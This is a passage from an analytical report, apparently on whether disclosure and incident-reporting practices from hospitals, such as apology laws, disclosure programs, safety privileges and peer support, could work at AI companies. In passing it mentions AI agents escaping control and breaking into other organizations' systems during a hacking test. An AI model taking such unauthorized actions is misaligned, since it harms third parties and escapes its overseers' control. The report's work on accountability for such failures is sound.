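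Anonymity would also be harder to provide. NASA can anonymize a report by returning a strip of paper and blacking out a few lines. The record of an AI agent's actions may contain the company's name, its customers' data and working passwords throughout, and an investigator needs much of that detail to understand what went wrong. The 23 experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted on reporting attacks against AI agents warned that reports could leak data, and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. Attackers would want the system's recent descriptions of how agents break into things.

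Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbor for companies that disclose something damaging, and a private alliance could not waive a government's penalties anyway. Its organizers are counting on the existing habit of sharing information in computer security. Nvidia's Julien Soriano said there had been "very little pushback", but a company gives up nothing by supporting a draft. Security teams mostly share news of what attackers have done to them, while SAFE would ask them to report what their own agents had done to other people. Companies tended to withhold the worse cases of cyberattacks, so that record gives no reason for optimism about SAFE.

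In August, Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance, although their models had caused the escapes that prompted the proposal. By early December there was no public sign that SAFE had begun to accept reports.

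## Do apology laws and disclosure programs make people more open?

A rule that stops an employer or regulator from punishing someone for reporting an error doesn't stop the injured person from suing. American states have tried to reduce doctors' fear of lawsuits by changing what a jury may hear. Some hospitals have instead changed what they do after a patient is hurt. The evidence for the hospitals' approach is better, though most of it is about lawsuits rather than openness.

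Telling a patient about an error is separate from reporting it. A surgeon can tell a patient the whole truth without filing an incident report, so the hospital's other surgeons learn nothing, and a nurse can file a report that the patient never hears about. An apology law covers only the conversation with the patient, while the Patient Safety Act, a federal law from 2005, covers only the report. A disclosure program, in which a hospital tells patients about harm, investigates it and offers compensation where its care was at fault, needs both the conversation and the report.

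### What an apology law keeps out of court

Suppose a doctor overlooks a tumor on a scan, and the patient learns of the cancer a year later. The doctor says, "I'm so sorry you're going through this. I missed it on last year's scan." Under a *partial* apology law, the patient's lawyer can't use the first sentence in court as evidence of fault, but the jury may hear the second. A *full* apology law keeps both sentences out. Under either law, the lawyer can still get the scan and hire a radiologist to testify that any competent doctor would have seen the tumor.

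Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (Ross and Newman, 2021) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia had one by October 2020, but classifies only nine of the laws as full. Full laws protect admissions of error as well as expressions of sympathy. Doctors can't always tell which type their state has. Ohio's law protects statements of "apology". An appeals court decided in 2011 that this meant only sympathy, but in 2017 Ohio's courts decided that it covers admissions of error too.

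Legislators hoped that doctors protected by apology laws would apologize more, and that patients would then be less angry and sue less. Some evidence supported both ideas. In a survey of hospital risk managers published in 2003, 68 percent said they would apologize when responding to a mistake, but only 33 percent would accept responsibility. *The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2018) cites a study in which 24 percent of families who sued said they did so when they realized that doctors had not been completely honest with them. The same share sued because they needed money to care for the injured person.

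### Why two studies of apology laws disagree

Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, studied 225,319 malpractice payments from a federal database, all for events that happened between 1991 and 2007. States passed apology laws in different years, so Ho and Liu could compare the change in each state that passed one with the change over the same years in states that had none. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, works if the two groups of states would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Ho and Liu found no sign that the effects began before the laws did.

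The researchers first found that apology laws were associated with a 14 to 15 percent rise in the number of claims that ended in a payment and a 20 to 27 percent rise in the total paid. This could mean that more patients were suing, which would count against the laws, or that the same number were settling sooner. The database couldn't distinguish between the two because it included a claim only once somebody had paid it, which took almost four years on average.

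Ho and Liu favor the second explanation. In the four states that had passed their laws before 2002, the increase came mostly from recent events. It shrank to about zero for older events, where nearly every case had had time to finish. Cases involving death or major permanent injury were about 19 percent more likely to be resolved in any given year, and payments in those cases fell by 14 to 17 percent ($55,000 to $73,000). Claims for the least serious injuries fell by 17 to 18 percent. If this explanation is right, the laws did roughly what legislators wanted.

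McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, came to the opposite conclusion using better records, which came from a national insurer and covered 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty over eight years. The insurer asked them not to name the specialty. An earlier version of the study used 3,517 claims from 2004 to 2011, and about three quarters of the doctors were surgeons (Vanderbilt University, 2017). The insurer's files also included claims that ended without a payment, which the federal database omits and which made up more than half of the total.

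For surgeons, apology laws made no substantial difference. For other doctors in the specialty, the number of claims didn't change, but claims became 46 percent more likely to turn into lawsuits and average payments more than doubled, according to a Vanderbilt summary on Newswise. Van Horn concluded that people sue for money and that an apology is not enough.

The researchers think the difference between surgeons and other doctors comes from what patients already know. A patient with a sponge left in their abdomen can guess that the surgeon made a mistake, but one whose illness gets worse after years of visits to the same doctor usually can't tell a missed diagnosis from bad luck unless the doctor apologizes. The jury never hears the apology, but the patient now knows to look for other evidence.

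This effect could be strong. Suppose careless treatment injures 100 patients, and half of those who know about the error sue. After a new law, every doctor apologizes, and the apologies work so well that only a quarter of the patients sue.

| Type of error | Patients who know without an apology | Lawsuits before the law | Lawsuits after everyone gets an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually obvious | 90 | 45 | 25 |
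| Usually hidden | 20 | 10 | 25 |

The apologies are equally good in both rows, but they cut lawsuits by almost half where errors are obvious and more than double them where errors are hidden.

Real apologies probably work less well than this, because most of the laws are partial, meaning they protect only expressions of sympathy. A doctor who follows a lawyer's advice under a partial law will say sorry and explain nothing, which may make a patient suspicious without making them less angry. Ross and Newman cite research in which partial apologies sometimes led to worse results than no apology. The study of the insurer's records covered only partial laws. Ho and Liu pooled partial and full laws after finding no significant difference between them, but they could easily have missed a difference because there were so few full laws and most were only a few years old.

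The two studies disagree mainly about what the numbers mean. Ho and Liu also found more paid claims after the laws passed, but their evidence that claims were simply being paid sooner depends heavily on four states. The later study is better evidence on whether patients sue more, because its data covered every claim. Its main weakness is that the striking results come from non-surgeons, who made up a quarter of the doctors in the single specialty it covered.

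Insurance prices also suggest that the laws increased doctors' risk. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2021) analyzed nineteen years of malpractice premiums and found that apology laws raised them by 10 to 16 percent, adding about $7,200 a year for obstetricians and about $5,000 for surgeons. Ho and Liu had found almost no effect on premiums, but their price data ended in 2005, when many of the laws were new or hadn't passed yet. McMichael's study of 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks found that patients stayed longer after states passed apology laws. He reads this as a sign of defensive medicine, care that doctors give mainly to avoid lawsuits.

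None of these researchers observed an apology. Ho and Liu say they assume doctors apologized more once it was safer. If the laws increased lawsuits because doctors told patients about hidden errors, they made doctors more open even though they didn't reduce lawsuits, and some injured patients received money they would not otherwise have known to ask for. But doctors may have said no more than before, and the extra lawsuits may have another cause. The studies can't distinguish between these explanations, and they provide even less evidence about incident reports, which apology laws don't cover.

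### From the event to the offer

A disclosure program requires much more of a hospital than an apology law does. Suppose a doctor orders a patient's blood thinner stopped before an operation, but the order doesn't reach the ward and a nurse gives another dose. The patient bleeds badly and needs a second operation.

The program starts when somebody reports the event. An on-call safety team decides it is serious enough and finds someone to coach the surgeon for the first conversation. Within a day or so, the surgeon tells the patient what happened, as far as anyone knows, and says the hospital is investigating. The surgeon expresses regret but doesn't guess at the cause, since an early guess may be wrong. The hospital may also put the bill on hold.

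Over the next weeks or months, reviewers interview staff to decide whether the care was reasonable and, if not, whether it caused the harm. Suppose they find that the ward's software had shown the canceled order as active. The hospital and its insurer then meet the patient, who may bring a lawyer. They explain what went wrong, accept responsibility, describe how they are fixing the software, and offer compensation. If the reviewers had instead found the care reasonable, the hospital would have explained why, offered no money, and defended itself if the patient sued.

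Disclosure programs depend on internal reports, because a hospital can't tell patients about events it doesn't know about. Mayer's *A systems approach to communication and resolution program implementation* describes a program at ten MedStar hospitals that linked event reporting, investigation, early talks with the family and support for staff in one process. Several Massachusetts hospitals spent six to nine months setting up such a process, with presentations, posters, badge cards and a 24-hour pager number for clinicians, according to *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), a summary by the law firm BLG. An apology law comes with no training, which may partly explain why it does worse.

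### Results in Michigan, Illinois and Massachusetts

The University of Michigan's health system began to disclose errors and offer compensation in 2001. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000. Michigan had no apology law until 2011, so anything doctors admitted during this period could still be used against them.

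These are large changes, but a before-and-after comparison at one institution can't show what caused them. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. According to *The power and pain of words*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began in 2001 to require them to tell patients about unanticipated outcomes. Other hospitals were therefore under pressure to become more open at the same time. Ho and Liu note that hospitals which pioneer such programs often have a charismatic administrator who is changing other things too.

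Michigan's health system also had the unusual advantage of employing its doctors and owning the company that insured them, so one organization could decide to apologize, pay the patient and keep whatever it saved on lawyers.

A hospital that hid every error would have few claims, so a drop in claims doesn't show that a hospital has become more open. The most relevant evidence on openness comes from a 2016 study by Bruce Lambert and colleagues of the Seven Pillars program at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago. They used data from 2002 to 2014 and an *interrupted time series*, which tests whether a trend changes level or direction when the program starts. After the program began, incident reports nearly doubled and claims fell by about half. Legal fees and the cost per claim also fell.

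The most likely explanation for the doubling in reports is that staff reported a larger share of what went wrong. Lambert and colleagues didn't measure that share, so the hospital could have been harming more patients, but that is hard to believe when claims fell by half. It is much less certain that staff reported more because they were less afraid of lawsuits. The seven pillars also included better incident reporting and staff training, and the hospital might have received many of the extra reports if it had improved its reporting system without offering patients any money.

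*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a smaller study of labor wards, where reports of unintended events rose over the two years after the wards adopted a policy on reporting and disclosure. The wards had also adopted standard guidelines and regular feedback, and the study had no comparison group, so here too the rise may not be due to the policy.

In a stricter test of the effect on lawsuits, Michelle Mello and colleagues followed 989 events that went through disclosure programs at two Massachusetts hospital systems between 2013 and 2015. In 91 percent of them, the hospital decided the patient didn't qualify for compensation. When it did pay, the median payment was $75,000. Only 5 percent of the events led to a claim or lawsuit, so telling patients about harm did not bring the large number of claims hospital lawyers had feared.

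In 2018, Kachalia, Mello and colleagues compared four of the Massachusetts hospitals with similar hospitals that had no program. New claims and legal defense costs improved relative to the comparison hospitals at some of the four, but other outcomes, such as the time it took to resolve a claim, didn't change significantly. None of the four did worse. These results are much more modest than Michigan's, but they are probably closer to what an ordinary hospital should expect, because the comparison removes trends that affected all hospitals. They still support openness, since administrators who are afraid to tell patients the truth mainly need to know that doing so won't ruin the hospital.

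Most of the research measures outcomes that matter to lawyers and insurers. A rapid review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, found five studies of disclosure programs and apology laws. Three reported fewer claims, lower costs and quicker resolution, and another had mixed results. The review compared its studies on eight outcomes, including complaints and patient satisfaction, but not on the number of errors staff reported.

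### Where programs fail

The results in Washington State were worse. Mello and colleagues reported in 2016 on an attempt to run a program across six hospitals and clinics and a separate insurer that covered many of the doctors. The participants resolved some individual cases well, but they never got a joint program working. The insurer was removed from patient care, some doctors wouldn't take part, and the organizations didn't trust each other. When two parties may both owe compensation, the first to admit fault also risks having to pay the other's share.

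A hospital can also use a program selectively. It might disclose only the errors that patients have already noticed, or make offers only to patients who seem likely to sue. Its record would then look excellent, because its statistics would omit the events it left out of the program. The Massachusetts figures cover only events that somebody entered into the program, so they can't show how many others there were.

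*Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm*, a 2025 paper from a group of hospitals with disclosure programs, reports that hospitals implement these programs inconsistently and proposes standard ways to measure them. One obstacle is that clinicians and hospitals worry that measuring their openness could create legal risk. In *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) warn that an honest investigation can uncover problems with colleagues' behavior as well as with equipment, and that leaders have to be prepared for this. Boothman helped build Michigan's program, so he has an interest in defending disclosure programs, but the warning also explains why a hospital might prefer not to investigate some cases.

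Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, blame the lack of openness on human nature as well as the law. They write that after 25 years of effort, people still "hope if we keep our heads down, everything will blow over." A program that reduces the fear of lawsuits doesn't remove the shame of telling a patient what happened.

Some critics think the programs are bad for patients even when hospitals follow them. Teninbaum (2011) argues that they can lead injured people to accept less than a court would have given them. An injured patient without a lawyer may trust the hospital's own opinion of whether its care was reasonable, and in Massachusetts that opinion led hospitals to make no offer in nine events out of ten. The hospitals may have been right, since most harm in medicine isn't anyone's fault. But a patient needs independent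 advice and access to the facts to judge the decision properly.

### Protecting the report instead of the apology

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects what a hospital writes down to learn from an error, but doesn't cover its conversations with the patient. Hospitals can join a *patient safety organization*, a federally listed body that collects reports from many providers and looks for patterns. An analysis that a hospital prepares to send to one is privileged, so with narrow exceptions, a patient's lawyer can't obtain it or use it in court, and a licensing board can't use it to discipline a nurse. The act also forbids hospitals to punish staff for making good-faith reports meant for these organizations.

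The privilege doesn't cover the facts. In the blood-thinner case, the patient could still get the medical record, which would show the extra dose and when the nurse gave it, but not the memo in which the safety team argued that the hospital should have replaced its software years earlier. This is a compromise, because the team might never have written the memo without the privilege, but the memo may also be the best evidence of what the hospital knew.

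In 2019, federal inspectors found that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization under the act, and nearly all of those considered that work valuable. Some were unsure how far the act's protection went. Their doubt was reasonable, because Florida's Supreme Court had ruled in 2017 that the act didn't protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. A nurse who hears that a court has forced a hospital to hand over its reports may stop trusting the promise of confidentiality, even if the ruling applies only to Florida.

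No study seems to have measured whether the act raised the share of errors that staff report. Hospitals' capture rate had improved by 2018, mostly because of better detection.

### When privilege keeps people from writing things down

In cybersecurity, companies rely on a different privilege, and it seems to do the opposite of what the Patient Safety Act intended. After a cyberattack, the company often hires a lawyer, who then hires the technical investigators. The company can argue that the investigators' findings are part of its preparation for lawsuits, so the people suing it can't see them.

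For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on cybersecurity incidents, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who at the company could see the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report. As a result, the engineers responsible for preventing further attacks could know less about what had happened than the company's lawyers did.

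The lawyers had good reasons for their caution. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to the customers suing it. The judge thought the bank would have commissioned such a report even without a lawsuit, and the bank had shared the report with dozens of employees and several regulators. Lawyers could easily conclude that a report is harder to keep out of court if it is useful to engineers and many of them have read it.

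| | Patient Safety Act | Lawyer-led cyber investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Why the document is protected | The hospital wrote it to improve safety | A lawyer sought it to prepare for lawsuits |
| Effect of sharing it | Sharing with a listed safety organization is part of the bargain | Wide sharing can destroy the protection |
| What a cautious lawyer advises | Write the analysis inside the safety program | Write little and show it to few people |

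Privilege can therefore encourage or discourage written findings, depending on what a company must do to keep it. The interview study can't show how often lawyers suppress findings, and investigators who resent taking orders from lawyers may have exaggerated. Still, people in more than one profession described the same habits, and the lawyers' incentives make those accounts plausible.

Lawyers don't always prevent a written record. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a long report on Cruise's handling of its 2023 crash, and Cruise published it. But by then regulators had suspended Cruise's permits, so the company had little left to hide and a strong need to look honest.

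### Whether these remedies would work at an AI company

Disclosure programs depend on conditions that hospitals mostly take for granted: a patient to talk to, an insurer who will pay, a fairly settled idea of good care, and often a relationship that both sides want to keep. AI companies sometimes have some of these, but rarely all of them.

Some AI failures harm people or organizations that are as easy to identify as a hospital patient, such as the woman whom a Cruise car dragged, or Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke in. It is harder to identify who was harmed when a chatbot gives slightly wrong medical advice to thousands of people. The developer may be able to find the conversations, but it won't know which users followed the advice or became ill, and some will have used the chatbot without an account. It could notify everyone who received the bad answer, much as a carmaker recalls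 every car with a faulty part, but that is a different task from meeting with one patient's family.

Most of these users can't tell when a system has failed them, which also makes them more like a family doctor's patients than a surgeon's. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program, for example, sees only the rejection. If the explanation for the rise in lawsuits against non-surgeons is right, an apology from an AI company would often be the first sign that anyone had a claim. The company's lawyers would know that a law protecting the apology would not protect the company from the claims that followed.

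California, where many leading AI companies are based, has a partial apology law that isn't limited to medicine. It covers expressions of sympathy about the pain, suffering or death of someone in an accident. Cruise could have relied on it to express sympathy to the injured woman, but any admission of fault could still have been used as evidence. The law would have done little for OpenAI when it contacted Hugging Face, because nobody had been physically hurt and Hugging Face needed a technical account of the break-in.

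Insurance is a bigger obstacle. Michigan's health system insured itself, so it could decide alone to make an offer. A company with ordinary liability insurance usually needs its insurer's consent before admitting fault or promising money, and may lose its coverage if it doesn't get it. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies. A company without coverage could apologize without anyone's consent, but it would have to pay any claims itself. The largest AI companies could set aside their own money for claims, as Michigan did, but a small company building a product on somebody else's model probably couldn't.

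The lack of a settled standard of care may be the hardest condition to work around. Hospital reviewers can ask whether a competent surgeon would have done the same thing, and most surgeons would give similar answers. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue on June 27, supervising autonomous agents was not an established profession, and there was no body of cases to show what a reasonable supervisor would have done. A company that admitted its care was unreasonable would be helping to set the standard by which courts judge it later. A hospital that admits to one wrong dose mostly owes compensation to one patient, but if the AI company's flaw had affected 10,000 other users, its admission would also give each of them useful evidence.

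Many AI companies have lasting relationships with their business customers. A hospital that has built its work around a vendor's software can't easily switch, and the vendor wants the contract renewed, so both have a reason to be frank. But they are also likely to have separate insurers and to blame each other, as the hospitals and insurer in Washington State did. The administrator of the German wiki had no relationship with OpenAI, so OpenAI had less to lose by saying nothing than it would have with a customer.

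Of these remedies, a privilege modeled on the Patient Safety Act depends on the fewest of the missing conditions, because an engineer can analyze a failure without knowing who the victims are or who will pay them. The present act wouldn't be enough because it was written for health-care providers, which AI vendors generally aren't. It lets a hospital send a safety organization a privileged analysis of an error that involved an AI tool, but no comparable American law seems to exist for AI companies.

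A good privilege law for AI failures would protect an engineer's written analysis only if the company sent it to an independent safety body within a fixed time. It would leave the system's logs available to anyone the system had harmed, just as patients can still get their medical records. A law that instead protected whatever a company's lawyers chose to supervise would probably repeat what happened in cybersecurity. The law would also need to state that reporting to a regulator doesn't end the privilege, or lawyers will advise companies not to report.

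A disclosure program could start with a hospital and the vendor of an AI tool it already uses, where conditions are most favorable. The purchase contract could specify who investigates a failure, who talks to the patient and how the two will divide the cost, so that they aren't arguing about it while the patient waits for an explanation.

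## Does peer support lead to more reporting?

A privilege law can protect an engineer's written account of a failure, but it doesn't help an engineer who is too ashamed to write one. The obvious remedy for shame is *peer support*, confidential help from trained colleagues after a distressing event. Its supporters expect people who feel less ashamed to report more, but hardly anyone has tested this. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent studies of how hospitals treat staff after an incident, and none of those studies tracked whether staff then reported more.

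### How forYOU and RISE work

The University of Missouri's health system started its forYOU program in 2009, after interviewing staff about how they recovered from errors and other bad events. *Clinician Support*, by Hirschinger, Scott and Hahn-Cover, describes three levels of help. Managers and close colleagues learn to notice distress and offer comfort. If that isn't enough, a trained volunteer talks to the person alone or leads a session for the whole team. People who need more help see a counselor, psychologist or other professional.

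Staff can call forYOU themselves, or a manager, a volunteer or a safety investigator can refer them. Under the University of Missouri Health System's *Leadership-For YOU Team Activation-Policy* (2015), nobody has to accept help, and the conversation should focus on the person rather than the details of the case. Volunteers keep no personal notes, but they fill in a form, designed with the health system's lawyers, that records the kind of support, the person's profession and a few basic details.

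Albert Wu, who coined the phrase "second victim", co-founded a similar program at Johns Hopkins Hospital, Resilience in Stressful Events (RISE). A nurse can page RISE at any hour, and a volunteer responds within 30 minutes, usually in person. The two generally don't know each other. Volunteers learn to listen and empathize rather than try to fix the problem, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Continued Support for the Second Victims*. One trainer suggests asking callers to check their pulse and telling them they are safe.

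RISE volunteers don't question callers about the event. They keep everything confidential unless somebody seems to be in imminent danger, and the program doesn't report to supervisors, human resources or risk management. The Johns Hopkins Armstrong Institute's *Using the RISE Toolkit Preview* (2013) does advise hospitals to track calls, debrief volunteers and discuss cases at monthly meetings.

### Few people call about an error

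In its first five years, forYOU supported 1,075 people. It held 396 one-on-one conversations, averaging 24 minutes, and 83 group sessions. Medical errors were the subject of 67 of the conversations (17 percent) and only 2 of the group sessions. Most of the rest followed an unexpected outcome without an error, such as a sudden death, or a personal or professional crisis. About 10 percent of the people supported needed a referral.

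RISE received 119 calls in its first 52 months, involving about 500 people. About five of the calls (4 percent) concerned medical errors. Some callers at both hospitals may have described an error as an unexpected outcome, but most probably had no mistake to report. These programs mainly help people cope with grief and shock, which is worthwhile but can't produce many incident reports. Even if each of forYOU's 67 conversations about errors had led to a report that nobody would otherwise have filed, a system with 6,500 employees would have gained only about 13 reports a year.

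The programs are also poorly suited to reaching people who hide errors. Hirschinger and her coauthors found that staff often suffer in silence or wait for someone to approach them. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes a New York emergency department that offered support to doctors who asked for it and received very few calls over several years. In the review by Kyriakeli and colleagues, 31 percent of 331 referrals at a children's health system were self-referrals. About half came from managers and safety teams, who can refer someone over an error only if they already know about it.

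### Distress, turnover and the RISE cost study

Support doesn't reliably reduce distress either. *Avoiding 'second victims' in healthcare* (Simms-Ellis, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) found eight studies that tested whether peer support programs worked, and their results were mixed. In the only randomized trial, staff with and without the program had recovered equally well after six months. Nurses who had used RISE were more resilient than those who hadn't, but also more likely to be burned out, perhaps because exhausted people are more likely to call.

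Some newer studies are more encouraging. In one pediatric intensive-care unit, distress fell after 13 conversations with trained peers. But the study had no comparison group, and upset people often calm down without help.

The best-known claim for RISE is that it saves money. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of a Support Program for Nursing Staff*, Moran, Wu and colleagues (2017) estimated that it saves the hospital $1.81 million a year, mostly because fewer nurses quit. They based this on predictions rather than observed turnover, asking 36 Johns Hopkins nurses who knew about RISE how likely they would be to quit or take a day off after a stressful event, with and without the program.

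The researchers put the answers into a *Markov model*, which here moves simulated nurses between working, taking time off and having quit, one day at a time for a year. They assumed that a resignation costs the hospital $100,000, a day off about $212, and RISE $656 for each nurse it sees. The model gave these results:

| | Without RISE | With RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per nurse after a stressful event | $81,196 | $58,620 |
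| Share of nurses who quit within a year, implied by the model | about 80% | nearly 60% |

Multiplying the difference of $22,576 by the 80 nurses RISE saw in 2015 gives $1.81 million. Moran and colleagues don't highlight the quit rates in the second row, but these can be derived from the costs, since nearly all the expense comes from resignations. No hospital could keep running if four in five nurses quit in the year after a stressful event.

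The model produces such high rates because it applies the same chance of quitting every day. For nurses without RISE, that chance is 1.22 percent after a serious event, so only about 1 percent of them would still be in their jobs after 365 days. The researchers acknowledge that the real risk would probably decline over time.

They also reported that RISE saved money in 49,987 of 50,000 simulations, but running a model thousands of times doesn't make its assumptions more realistic. Their 95 percent interval runs from a loss of $3,006 to a gain of $161,278, which is hard to reconcile with only 13 simulations that didn't save money.

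RISE could still pay for itself. At $656 a nurse, it would need to prevent about one resignation for every 150 nurses it supported. But none of the 44 studies in the 2026 review tracked whether staff left their jobs.

### What researchers have measured

Kyriakeli and her coauthors registered effects on reporting and disclosure as their main outcomes before finishing their search. Of the 44 studies, 40 measured distress or recovery and 21 measured consequences for people's work, such as wanting to leave. One measured disclosure, a survey of Romanian nurses in which 12.5 percent said they had told a patient about a harmful event. Nurses who rated their hospital's safety culture higher were more likely to have apologized to a patient or family, but the survey didn't test peer support.

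One support program for intensive-care nurses did count harmful events, which fell from 50 to 33. The program taught mindfulness, but it also changed how nurses reported events and made management less punitive, so the fall can't be credited to the support alone. The count may also have fallen only because nurses reported fewer of the events that happened.

The review covered only studies published in English since 2021, and the researchers couldn't search some important databases, so they may have missed relevant studies. The earlier review by Simms-Ellis and colleagues goes back to 2010, but it can't supply the missing evidence because it excluded studies of efforts to change how often staff report errors.

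Scott's *Second Victim Support*, the most relevant older study, analyzed 4,228 responses to four staff surveys in Missouri between 2007 and 2013. About a quarter came from people who said a safety event in the past year had caused them problems such as anxiety or doubts about their ability. Those who had received support rated the hospital's safety culture higher on all 13 measures than those who hadn't, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant.

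The survey asked for opinions about safety, including error reporting, but Scott didn't compare the answers with the number of reports people filed. "Support" meant help from anyone in the health system, even a kind word from a friend. The first survey took place before forYOU existed. Units with considerate managers probably give more support and also get better ratings. Scott, who coordinates forYOU, has written with colleagues that a safe environment leads to "increased reporting", but they gave no figures.

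Supporters are relying on a chain of four assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People who have made an error get support | Some do, but people hiding an error usually have to ask for it |
| Support reduces their distress | Mixed, with no benefit in the one randomized trial found by the 2025 review |
| Less distress means less avoidance | Distressed staff more often want to leave or miss work |
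| Less avoidance means more reports | No direct test found |

The evidence for the third assumption comes mostly from surveys taken at one point in time. *Impact of second victim distress on healthcare professionals' intent to leave*, for example, covers 149 staff at two Finnish hospitals. It links distress to absence and thoughts of quitting, but neither shows whether staff report their errors.

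Support after one error could also affect whether people report later ones. A nurse whose colleagues were kind after one mistake could plausibly be quicker to admit another. A hospital could test this by introducing a support program on some wards before others, in random order, and comparing capture rates.

### Relief without a report

Peer support could also reduce reporting. Guilt tends to push people to make amends, and filing an incident report is one way to do that. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy stocks two drugs in nearly identical boxes. The patient is fine and nobody notices, but the nurse can't sleep. The nurse then calls a peer, hears that every good nurse has made a mistake like this, and sleeps well. By every measure in the distress studies, the program has worked. But the pharmacy still stocks both drugs in those boxes, and the nurse may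 now feel less need to report the mistake.

There is no evidence that this happens often, but the programs do little to prevent it. A volunteer who avoids the details of the case may never learn that the nurse hasn't reported it.

Hospitals could offer more practical help. In the studies that Simms-Ellis and her coauthors reviewed, staff wanted advice on investigations, legal questions and talking to the patient almost as often as they wanted peer support, but hospitals seldom provided that advice. Help with an incident form is more likely to produce a report than reassurance alone. Training people before an error happens also looks promising. After a one-hour class, medical students were more confident about coping with an error and knew more about where to report one, but nobody checked whether they later reported any.

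### Keeping a secret from the investigators

A volunteer who promises confidentiality may learn something the safety team needs. If a caller to RISE admits an unreported overdose and the patient is still in danger, the exception for imminent harm should apply. If the patient went home last month, it probably doesn't, and the volunteer has promised not to tell anyone about the error.

Breaking that promise would produce one report and might stop other people from calling. *Promoting the Psychological Well-Being of Healthcare Providers*, a review of 12 support programs, lists worries about confidentiality among the programs' obstacles. In Missouri, the office that coordinates forYOU also handles patient safety and risk management. This makes it easy for investigators to refer people for help, but a frightened nurse could reasonably wonder whether what she tells forYOU will reach investigators.

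The conversation may not be confidential in court either. A volunteer is usually a fellow nurse or doctor, not the caller's own doctor or lawyer, so the usual legal privileges may not apply, and a patient's lawyer could seek to use an admission such as "I never checked the label". De Wit, Marks and Natterman compared the laws of five American states in *Supporting second victims of patient safety events* (2013) and found that protection varied substantially. They called for clear legislation because uncertainty alone could keep people from seeking support.

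Hospital lawyers have often responded by telling distressed staff to discuss the event only with investigators, according to the trade publication HealthLeaders. That protects the hospital but leaves staff without anyone else to talk to about what happened. The rules against notes and questions are a compromise, since a volunteer who knows little about the case has little to tell a court. But they also make it harder for the volunteer to help with a report.

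A volunteer could end every conversation by explaining how to file a report and offering to find someone to help, without asking whether the caller has anything to report. This would keep the promise of confidentiality and might reduce the risk that callers feel relieved after talking and then don't file a report.

### Red-teamers and engineers

Discussion of mental health in AI testing has concentrated on red-teamers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teamers' distress is a workplace-safety problem. To find out whether a chatbot will write racist propaganda, a tester may have to repeatedly imitate a white supremacist and record what the model produces. The paper cites research in which red-teamers described nightmares, intrusive thoughts and guilt, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job.

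Knowing that the model isn't a person may not fully protect testers from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. They still reacted, though less strongly, when she communicated only by text.

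The paper is an argument by analogy and includes no new survey of testers. Its remedies come from the practices of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Actors, for example, have routines for leaving a role behind, and a tester could similarly use a separate computer profile when playing hostile characters. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) had already noted that there was little research on the psychological effects of this work.

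AI companies have partly recognized the problem. OpenAI's description of its work with outside red-teamers mentions mental-health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Anthropic measured its testers' well-being in one study and found that they felt positive about the work. Volunteers and crowdworkers, though, get only the support organizers choose to provide.

This support is for distress caused by harmful material, not distress at having caused harm. A tester who gets a model to describe torture may feel sick, but has done the job well, and reporting the result is part of that job. Shame might stop the tester from asking for help, but there is less reason for it to stop the report. An engineer whose update led a chatbot to recommend dangerous doses to patients has to report their own mistake. Limiting exposure to violent text is sensible for the tester but would not help the engineer.

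The two kinds of distress can overlap. Pendse and colleagues use the idea of *moral injury*, the guilt and shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. A red-teamer who missed a flaw that later hurt someone or an on-call operator who let a dangerous test continue could feel it. Either might have a reason to keep quiet that a tester upset by violent text doesn't have.

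Nondisclosure agreements make it harder for testers to get help. Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements may cover the flaws testers find but not how the work made them feel, so testers from different companies could support each other in independent group chats. But it would be hard for a tester to explain a nightmare without mentioning what the model did. After the dismissals of October 2026, testers at OpenAI may also be reluctant to message outsiders at all.

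An AI company could instead copy RISE and offer support to engineers and on-call staff as well as testers. A small company would struggle to find a volunteer the caller didn't know. Volunteers would also need to talk with callers in person or by phone, because a company chat system would keep a written record, which forYOU's volunteers avoid by taking no notes.

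## Do legal duties and outside detection find what people withhold?

Making engineers feel supported won't persuade a company to disclose failures it would rather keep quiet about. Governments have tried to get companies to disclose serious failures by requiring reports and punishing companies that don't file them. These rules work only if someone can tell when a company has broken them, and detection has been the weak point in medicine and road safety for years.

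### Hospitals that had to report harm

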